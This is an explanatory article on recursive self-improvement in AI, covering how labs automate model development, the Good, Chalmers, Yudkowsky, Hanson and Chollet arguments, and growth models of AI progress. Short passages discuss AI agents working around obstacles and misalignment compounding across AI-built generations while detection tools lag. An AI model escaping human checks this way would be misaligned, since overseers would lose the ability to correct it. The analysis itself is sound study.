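# Recursive self-improvement of AI and why capability gains are hard to predict

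## What recursive self-improvement means and how AI models are built

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems are then better at making further improvements. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, arguing that a sufficiently capable machine could design better machines, so it might be the last invention people need to make. For decades no system could plausibly attempt this. Then language models learned to write and run code. The term "recursive self-improvement" spread widely in June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which describes how much development work the company had handed to its own model, Claude.

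Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in how much they require. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which the company said in June it did not yet have. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, require only that a system modify itself, keep the changes, and use the new version both for later tasks and for further changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does not require any single system to rewrite itself. It says a whole research operation of agents, people, automated tests and computers can improve recursively, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A coding assistant that saves an engineer an afternoon meets this condition only if the engineer spends that time making a better assistant.

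### Three uses of the phrase

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To build an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, developers put the model inside a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, while the scaffold is ordinary code and text that people and the agent itself can edit.

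The easiest kind of self-improvement to build is a program that edits its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, picks an earlier version of a coding agent from an archive, changes its code, and tests the result before deciding whether to store it. The model's weights don't change. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that much of what looks like a model improving itself is improvement to the scaffold around it.

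Other researchers use the phrase for a model that learns from data or rewards it generates itself. SEAL, for example, generates training material, updates its weights on it, and uses the updated model's performance as a reward for generating better material. The weights do change in this case, but the quality of the self-generated signal limits the gain. Models trained repeatedly on only their own output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned, an effect called model collapse. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that such closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to run one. They also conclude that nobody has established the minimum amount of outside information needed to prevent the degradation.

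In the sense that matters most for forecasts, recursive self-improvement describes a laboratory whose models do a growing share of the work on their successors, even if no single program changes itself. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, found faster code for matrix multiplication (the basic operation of AI training) and better schedules for data centres, and Google used both in its own AI infrastructure. Sceptics accept such cases but dispute that they count as recursive self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers stress the gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the entire effort.

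Some notation helps to show how the three differ. Zhou and colleagues write the system in round *t* as a pair, A(t) = (M(t), H(t)), where M is the model with its weights and H is the scaffold. One round of improvement is then

A(t+1) = U(A(t))

where the update procedure U proposes a changed version, collects feedback on it, and decides what to keep. A program that edits its own code usually changes H. Self-training changes M. In a laboratory M and H both change, and agents also take over steps of U that people used to perform. Good's idea needs this last part: U has to get better as A does. If U stays fixed, the system may go on improving for a long time without getting any better at improving.

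### From an idea to a released model

AI R&D is all the work of making AI models. Anthropic divides it into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). How much of this work agents can take over depends a good deal on the stage.

A new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, begins with an **idea**, such as a different mix of training data or a change to the network's design. An agent can produce ideas easily, but choosing among them takes research taste, the skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. In June 2026, Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and people in this skill.

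Training a full-size model to test every idea would cost too much, so researchers first train one small model with the change and another without it, then check whether the benefit seems to hold as size increases. Once someone has set the goal and the measure of success, an agent can do nearly all of this work and write much of the code for experiments and for the systems that feed data to thousands of chips. Claude reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged, but the company still found that human review had become a bottleneck because there was so much more code to read.

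In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The computation runs for weeks or longer, and people monitor it because hardware fails and training can go wrong. Agents can take over some of this monitoring and repair. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting. This would normally take two to three days.

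The next stage is **reinforcement learning**, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agents can write the tasks and graders, and sometimes run the process. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that spent several weeks improving a pretrained model with 30 billion weights. Over four rounds, without human intervention, it proposed changes to data and methods, launched the training runs, read the scores and chose what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. However, people had set the objective and the range of options to search, so the idea stage was mostly done before the system started.

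**Evaluation** means testing the model's abilities and its safety. Agents can build and run tests, but someone has to decide whether a good score really shows that the model is capable or safe. Three terms from this stage recur in arguments about the speed of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here is the time skilled people take to do the task, which the evaluation group METR measured by hiring and timing them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index used in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, often somewhat below 100% because some of the questions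 are faulty.

At **release**, the company starts serving the model to users, and engineers (or agents) keep the service running. For RSI, the important users are the company's own researchers, who use the new model to help with the next round of ideas, experiments and code. They may get it before the public does. Anthropic's records, for example, list internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release.

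Real development is less orderly than this. In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI considered sorting research work by training stage but decided against it, because a task like writing experiment code occurs in several stages and actual training has many more branches than "pretraining, then post-training". It instead listed over sixty tasks in six categories. Monitoring training runs is one group of tasks, and keeping the hardware working is another.

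### The inputs to progress

A laboratory uses four inputs to make better models: researchers' labour, experiment compute, algorithmic progress and training compute. Researchers use experiment compute, the computing power for trying out ideas, to search for better methods. Their search produces algorithmic progress, which means improvements that give the same capability for less training compute. Training compute is the computing power used to train the model itself.

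Effective compute combines the last two by multiplication:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained from algorithmic progress

Suppose a company trains its new model with four times the compute of the old one. Since the old model was trained, its researchers have found one method that halves the compute needed for a given result and another that cuts it by a third. These are gains of 2 and 1.5, which multiply to 3 if the methods work independently. Effective compute has therefore grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. If agents helped find another doubling, the factor would be 24 with no additional chips, which is why so much of the debate is about algorithmic progress. Willison (2026) quotes a passage about such "compute multipliers" whose writers expect Claude to discover them entirely on its own, at an accelerating rate. But effective compute is still an input, and Epoch AI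 points out that no one knows how much of it would match the best human researchers.

AI can speed up researchers' work without speeding up AI progress by the same amount. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI raises the amount of research work people get done in a given time. Overall acceleration is the factor by which AI capabilities as a whole improve faster than before, and it is usually much smaller. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a speed-up of labour as how much faster a company's employees would have to work to provide the same benefit as the AI. Staff who work five times faster would not necessarily produce research five times faster, because labour is only one input and they would still have to wait for the same chips to finish their experiments.

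Compute is also easier for outsiders to check than labour or ideas. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

### A scale of automation

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, uses the labels AL0 to AL5 and reports how much of the company's own research AI performs.

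| Level | Short name | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI | AI adds nothing. |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text; the work itself does not change. |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything. |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. |
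| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves. |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. |

For monitoring a training run, AL2 might be a model that explains an error message to the engineer on duty, and AL4 might be an agent that finds the fault, restarts the run and asks for approval. Levels apply to tasks rather than laboratories, so one laboratory could be at AL5 for running tests and AL1 for choosing research directions. Averaging its levels across tasks would hide this difference.

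Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also names a deeper problem, which is that the list describes how people do research today. AI systems might never need some of the tasks on it, such as writing a memo for colleagues, and they might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all. So a laboratory could have a closed loop without reaching AL5 on every task.

### What improves, and who checks it

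Chen, Wang and Qu sort 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes, one of which is what the system improves. The largest group, 393 papers, covers behaviour in use, where agents revise their answers or build up skills and scaffolds as they work. Another 340 papers cover models that generate their own training signal, and 318 cover the evaluator, which decides whether one version is better than another. Only 139 are about systems that do AI research itself. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

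The other axis is how much people are involved. They may review every change ("human in the loop"), or use an automatic signal to select changes while they audit outcomes and control deployment ("human on the loop"). In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall into the human-on-the-loop category and study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, where the system improves against a fixed, external standard. Open-ended RSI would also change the standard or the improvement process itself, with no external constraint.

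The counts are approximate. Keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts sorted most of the papers, and one person made the corrections. The survey can also only include what companies publish, which probably leaves out the most advanced work.

### What would count as a closed loop

Human review is an awkward test of automation in a laboratory, because people may keep approving work long after their approval has stopped mattering. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, instead asks what would happen if the people left. AI research reaches *adequacy* when AI systems alone could make any progress, however slow. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI systems would slow research more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when research would go faster without people. Cotra defines full automation as a point slightly beyond parity, where the leading company's progress would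 slow by less than 25% if it dismissed its whole technical staff. In April 2026, Cotra thought that agents had probably not reached adequacy and that research without people would stop within weeks, but would not have been shocked to be wrong. Nobody is likely to test this by removing the people when AI systems can only just manage without them.

Passing this test would show that the loop can run without people, but not that it is recursive, because a system with a fixed method of improvement might keep making gains indefinitely. To establish recursion, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, require a swap test. This test gives the earlier and the later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce. To support a claim that the gains compound, the advantage must grow over repeated swap tests. Of the 90 studies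 they examined that describe their own systems as RSI, 26 claimed a better improver, 23 of those reported some related comparison, and 4 made the comparison from identical starting points at a matched budget.

Researchers can afford to run this comparison on prototypes. A frontier laboratory would have to give last year's model and this year's model the same code, staff and chips, and let each work on a successor, which could mean paying for two full training runs to get one measurement. The evidence from laboratories is therefore mostly indirect.

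## The argument for an intelligence explosion, and the objections to it

The argument that a self-improving loop would speed up is some sixty years older than the laboratories' evidence. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess how the later ones would work, because ultraintelligent machines would be designing them. His reasoning about what happens next takes only a few lines and comes down to five steps:

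1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine will be better than people at designing machines, and can design one better than itself.
4. The same is true of each new machine in turn.
5. So intelligence will keep rising until it is far beyond the human level.

Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it was certain to follow once the first ultraintelligent machine existed. He claimed this machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

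Good's argument depends most on step 4, though for decades the more obvious doubt was whether anyone could build the first machine, which he expected by 2000. That machine would be the best work of human designers, so a machine that designs better than they do should be able to improve on it. The next machine would have a harder job, because it would have to improve on the work of a designer that was already better than people. Good gives no reason in his few lines to think it would do so by a useful margin.

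How much each generation improves on the last matters a great deal. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above where it started. If every generation gained 10%, the machines would by the forty-ninth generation be a hundred times as intelligent as at the start.

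### Three versions of the crucial premise

The philosopher David Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also divides the development of superintelligence into three stages. People first build AI at the human level, then someone extends it beyond the most intelligent human, and then the intelligence explosion makes it as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice.

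The middle stage requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning that improving the method yields more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron probably isn't extendible, since a more accurate copy would not be any smarter. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's models are built this way, so this part of the argument looks stronger than it did in 2010.

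Chalmers restates the argument for any ability G, such as programming, because some people deny that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. G(x) is the level of that ability in system x, and G′(x) is the highest level among the systems that x could create. The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that people can create a system with δ times as much G as they have, for some δ greater than 1. The second is that G′ rises at least in proportion to G from then on. Each generation then multiplies G by at least δ, so after *n* generations G is at least δⁿ times its starting level.

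This version fits current AI well, because models are good at programming and programming is part of building them. But it only shows that G explodes. Other abilities also grow if they correlate with G, and Chalmers treats whether they do as an open question. Programming ability might improve quickly while the ability to solve scientific or social problems lags behind.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term RSI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the premise as a question about investment, asking what return a system gets when it uses its gains in thinking to improve its thinking further. He borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. The reaction grows if k is above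 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

If the equivalent of k for AI is below 1, self-improvement dies out. In many search problems, each equal gain in performance requires exponentially more computing, so a system that does an amount of work *w* gains roughly log(*w*), and using that gain to improve itself further adds almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI becomes one more contributor to a world economy that already grows exponentially. If k is far above 1, a system that rewrites its software or acquires more hardware can soon do so again on a larger scale.

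Yudkowsky defends the last possibility with an argument from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to make their brains bigger or faster, as an AI could. Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Even if it holds, it is evidence only about progress up to human intelligence.

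Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, wrote the best-known book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014). The online reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his model as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom calls a transition from human level to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Neither quantity has a unit, so their ratio is more useful for sorting out disagreements than for making predictions.

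Bostrom argues that recalcitrance might be low around the human level, partly because a machine that reads very fast could learn a lot from the internet. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one reader replies that this gain can happen only once, and that developers would probably have used it up before reaching human level. This happened with language models, which learned from an enormous body of writing long before they could do research. The case for a fast takeoff then rests on optimization power growing hugely once the system does most of the work on itself. The same reader objects that effort on many kinds of projects grows all the time without any one project coming to rival the rest of the world.

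### What agency adds

Good's argument covers what a machine could design, but not how the design work would get done. If a model can only answer questions, a person has to copy its suggested change into the training code, run it, wait, paste the error message back and ask what to do next. Anthropic's staff worked roughly like this with early chatbots. An agent edits the file, starts the run, reads the result and chooses the next change itself.

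Suppose each experiment takes ten minutes, and a person needs another twenty to look at the result and set up the next one. That person can run 16 experiments in an eight-hour day. An agent that needed no time to think could run 144 in 24 hours. This gain comes from no longer waiting for a person, so it doesn't require a cleverer model.

The same is true of uranium. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons, which come out almost immediately, had given the same k alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Having a person carry results to and from a model causes the same kind of delay, and so does needing a chip factory that takes years to build.

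An agent can also work around obstacles, unlike a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky writes that the bricks in a uranium pile will not try to push a neutron-absorbing rod back out. But if an AI agent has to wait for chips to run an experiment, it may look for a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

Chalmers concludes that an explosion would also be limited if the AI only answered questions or did set tasks and had no goals of its own, though he doubts that people would stop at building such AI for long. But agency only shortens each cycle of improvement. An agent that tests poor ideas, or can't tell a real improvement from a lucky run, will not get far no matter how many experiments it completes.

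Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion, since people might decide against building self-improving machines, or the machines might not care to build successors. Yudkowsky replies that almost any goal is easier to reach with more ability, so most systems with goals would have a reason to improve themselves. In a laboratory, a system hardly needs its own motive to improve, because the company sets the goal.

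### Environment and culture

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, published an essay arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In its opening, which appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he cites a 2015 survey in which 29% of AI researchers thought such an explosion likely or highly likely.

Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a particular set of problems, so improving the brain alone cannot increase it. He points out that children who grow up without human culture do not develop normal human abilities, and that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world. In his view, civilisation as a whole designs AI, using its books, computers and billions of brains, and a single machine could no more design a better AI by itself than a single person could. *The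 intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a related distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) responds to Chollet's use of a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but points out that the real world contains patterns, so it is not a random sample of possible problems. For example, a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is about two thirds. The rule does well with any coin of fixed bias, even if the bias isn't known beforehand. People can spot many more kinds of pattern than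 this rule covers, and a machine might spot more than people.

As for high IQs, Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what other designs could do. Nobody watching the cleverest chimpanzee would have predicted a Moon landing. His favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from nothing in three days and became far better than any human player, without a culture of Go players to learn from. But Go has fixed rules and a clear result to every game, which research seldom has. The example shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture, but not whether it could in AI research.

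AI agents in a laboratory learned from civilisation's writing and work with its tools and alongside its engineers, so they are very unlike the isolated brain that Chollet had in mind. His stronger point is that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts start to hold it back, which he says is why science has advanced steadily instead of exploding. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has always had bottlenecks and still grows exponentially. He broadly agrees that scientific progress has been steady in recent times, but blames bureaucracy.

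He suggests that if researchers could think a thousand times faster, AI progress might speed up by a factor of only fifty, so 95% of the extra speed would be wasted. Even a fiftyfold speedup, though, is hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI.

### Many small contributions

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long public debate about these questions in late 2008. Hanson's main objection is that innovation doesn't come in pieces big enough for one system to leave everyone else behind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many small advances and occasional bigger ones, and that no academic field advances in large jumps when measured by citations. He also put AI at least a century away, which now looks much too late, but his point about small pieces doesn't depend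 on that estimate.

In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), Hanson argues that firms are already superintelligences of a sort and that they improve only slowly.

Hanson still expects fast growth. According to Yudkowsky, he expects AI to shorten the time in which the world economy doubles to somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky classes this view as k slightly above 1, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. They disagree mostly about whether growth would stay spread across the economy or become concentrated in one system or company.

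Yudkowsky replies that large groups of people are bad at combining their thinking. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. A sufficiently good mind with fast access to its own tools might likewise outdo a much larger group that has to communicate by talking. This is a fair point about thinking, but AI research also needs chips, electricity and data, which a system cannot supply by thinking harder.

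Another reply is that, even if progress consists of thousands of small contributions, as Hanson argues, a company that can run thousands of agents may be able to make many of those contributions itself. Such a company would differ from the firms Hanson has in mind because it could copy its best workers.

### Harder gains and unreliable judges

People find the easy improvements first, so each further gain may take more work than the last. Chollet adds that as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. Yudkowsky answers that this is partly because each person has to start learning from nothing, while software can be copied with its knowledge intact.

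Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious way self-amplification could fail, but he thinks it unlikely that evolution happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence. He also argues that small differences in ability can have large effects, and compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of the kind. But Turing was also working at the start of a new field, when much was left to discover, so the example doesn't separate the effect of his ability from that of his timing.

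Speed might make up for some of the loss. Chalmers recounts an early argument of Yudkowsky's in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work by its designers. Once AIs are the designers, they work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. The endless series would finish in four years. Physics rules out an endless series, and Yudkowsky later stopped using the argument to predict dates. Chalmers concludes, more modestly, that a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an explosion.

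How quickly returns diminish has to be measured and can't be deduced from principle. It depends on whether each generation of AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

Another problem is telling whether a successor is really better. A weaker judge can sometimes do this. Yudkowsky points out that the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess, could not predict its moves, or they would have played as well as it did. They could still predict that it would win, and anyone could check the result. It is similarly easy to check whether new code runs faster. A new general-purpose model is much harder to judge, because it may score higher on every test and still be worse in some way that nobody tested.

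Anthropic worries about this in the case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. Today's models show it only rarely. If models build their successors, misalignment could become more common and harder to understand with each generation, and people might not build the tools to detect it. This would not necessarily slow the loop down, because a laboratory with a poor judge could keep making real gains in whatever it measures while other qualities got worse. So the objection counts more against the hope that each successor will be better in the ways people want than against the prediction of rapid change.

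### The argument in 2026

*When AI builds itself* makes a case for acceleration that does not depend on Good's first machine. Anthropic observes that insights like the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents are now good at this work. If progress depends mainly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how soon it gets the results, automating the routine work will speed up progress even if no agent ever has a brilliant idea.

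Like Hanson's view, this argument holds that progress is mostly small steps, but it leads to a different conclusion about what a single company can do. It assumes a much less capable machine than Good did, but it also establishes less, since faster research alone is not an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic itself raises the objection that choosing problems matters most and that people still do it. It answers that acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because each researcher could direct far more work. But if choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and Claude takes over the other 95%, the researcher can direct at most twenty times as much work, however good Claude becomes at the rest, because all of the researcher's time then goes to choosing. That gain is very large, but it happens only once. For it to compound, better models would also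 have to reduce the time that choosing takes or make each choice more productive.

Choosing experiments well is no less valuable when labour is cheap. Suppose one researcher's ideas work one time in ten and another's work one time in three. If chips were plentiful, the first could simply try more ideas, but when they are scarce, the first needs more than three times as much experiment compute for each success. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas than it has the capacity to pursue, which is when choosing well matters most.

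Anthropic's other answer is that taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. Its early measurements of Claude's research judgement suggest this, though the company says it is unclear whether current training methods can produce that ability. This is the better of the two answers. If it is right, the limit of twenty in the example disappears, because people no longer have to do the choosing.

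*When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures, which differ largely on this point.

In the first scenario, **the trend stalls**. More data and compute may not give AI the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea on the scale of the Transformer. Shortages of chips or electricity could also stall it. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the abilities it can measure has begun to level off, but it expects large changes even if one happens. In the first weeks of a security project called Glasswing, for example, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than people could fix them.

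In the second future, **efficiency gains keep compounding** while people continue to set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this future. It also expects the slowest remaining steps to limit the overall pace, as human code review already does. Whether the gains compound depends on the point about taste, since people still choose the problems.

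In the third, **AI systems build their own successors**. The pace depends on compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. People mostly check the work of what Anthropic calls a "virtual lab". This is the closest of the three to what Good described.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in such predictions. Salvaggio, writing two days before the company's shares were due to start trading, calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. But *When AI builds itself* also argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, which a company would not usually tell investors. It also does not predict that a self-improving laboratory would transform everything at once. For example, learning what a drug does over decades of use will still take decades, however fast the research goes.

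## Growth models: when self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Nobody can test Chalmers's proportionality thesis as he stated it, because there is no unit for the ability to design intelligent systems. Economists have a more modest version that uses measurable quantities. They ask how much research it takes to improve a technology by a given amount, and how much more the next improvement of the same size will take. Charles Jones set out the standard model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. More recently, researchers at Epoch AI, the research organisation Forethought and several universities have applied it to AI. Much of the argument about whether self-improvement would speed up or fade now depends on the value of one parameter in that model, r.

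### The growth equation

Let A be software efficiency, which algorithmic progress raises, and let L be the amount of research labour. In the Jones model,

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · L^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ covers crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1 they fall short of that, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β covers how quickly the easy improvements run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is what people usually mean by the pace of progress:

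growth rate of A = c · L^λ / A^β

If β is above zero and L stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. A field can then keep growing at a steady rate only by adding researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all followed this pattern.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives

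growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if it is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1, each doubling of effort yields one doubling of the AI workforce, which is just enough to produce the next doubling.

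The step from A to L assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies. That is true if A measures how efficiently a model runs. But most estimates of r use training efficiency, and more efficient training gives a company a smarter model, not more copies of it. Chan and colleagues get the same equation in that case only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, remarks that a growth model in which copies multiply describes a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He thinks this makes it something of a lower bound, since a company could also put its effort into smarter systems. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less sure which way the error goes, noting that infinite copies of GPT-2,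 a language model from 2019, would arguably do very little.

### What a small error in r does

If β = 1, then λ equals r and the growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1). At r = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. At r = 0.7, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.81, so the next takes about 23% more time. The table below shows successive doubling times when the first doubling takes six months.

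| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings | Time until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 4 times the start | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.05 | 3.4% shorter | 1.4 times | 4.3 years | 14.7 years |
| 1 | the same | unchanged | 5 years | never |
| 0.95 | 3.5% longer | 0.7 times | 5.9 years | never |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | one eighth | 15.1 years | never |

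If the true value is 0.95 but the estimate is 1.05, the forecast will be endless acceleration instead of fading progress. Yet the two cases would look much alike for years. Software becomes about a thousand times as efficient after ten doublings, and the two cases reach that point only about a year and a half apart.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a version of the equation in which improvements arrive at random times. They calculate how many improvements an observer with a perfect record of arrival times would need to see to tell acceleration from steady growth. If each improvement raises A by 1% and the observer accepts a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 130 improvements when λ − β is 0.39, by which time A has grown less than fourfold. When λ − β is 0.05, it gives about 510, by which time A has grown more than 150-fold. Real observers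 would need longer because they see papers and model releases instead of such a record.

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI. These values make r about 1.39, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, software would be improving ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. However, a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make more than twice the progress, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic. With the same r and a λ of 0.5, progress would accelerate much more gently, with each doubling taking about 91% as long as the one before.

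Progress can still be very fast, and the total gains large, when r is below 1, because "fades" in these models means only that progress is slowing. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, the chips of a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands of people. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, a thousandfold rise in labour would immediately make progress about 126 times as fast. After ten doublings, it would still be about 16 times as fast as before the rise. This calculation is not a forecast, because it ignores every limit except crowding and ideas getting harder to find.

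### Why the model must break before infinity

When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as they did in Yudkowsky's early argument about computing speed. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the model reaches the tenfold pace after 17 months and infinity after about 19, so all the remaining doublings must fit into two months. They take this as a sign that the model no longer applies. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, chip speed is limited, and r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

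Ord looks at the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the loop. A can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If a laboratory always needs at least a week to test a new version and put it to work, it can only get through a finite number of versions by any given date. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their model, in which any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. Growth is still very fast. The logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r in every delay period, so the number of digits in A grows exponentially.

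Ord also shows that whether A becomes infinite depends heavily on the choice of formula. If dA/dt equals A·log(A) instead of A raised to a power above 1, growth is still faster than any exponential, but A never becomes infinite. Economists chose powers for convenience, and they cannot tell from the data which formula is right. Ho and Whitfill note that economists have only checked the Jones model on economies that grow by a few per cent a year. The model implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but they would still have to run experiments and wait for them to finish.

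### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. Suppose software efficiency triples each year. If research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, r is log 3 divided by log 2.4, or 1.25. If it grows 3.5-fold, r is 0.88. So the estimate depends on how the researcher measures effort, for example by staff, published papers, money or compute.

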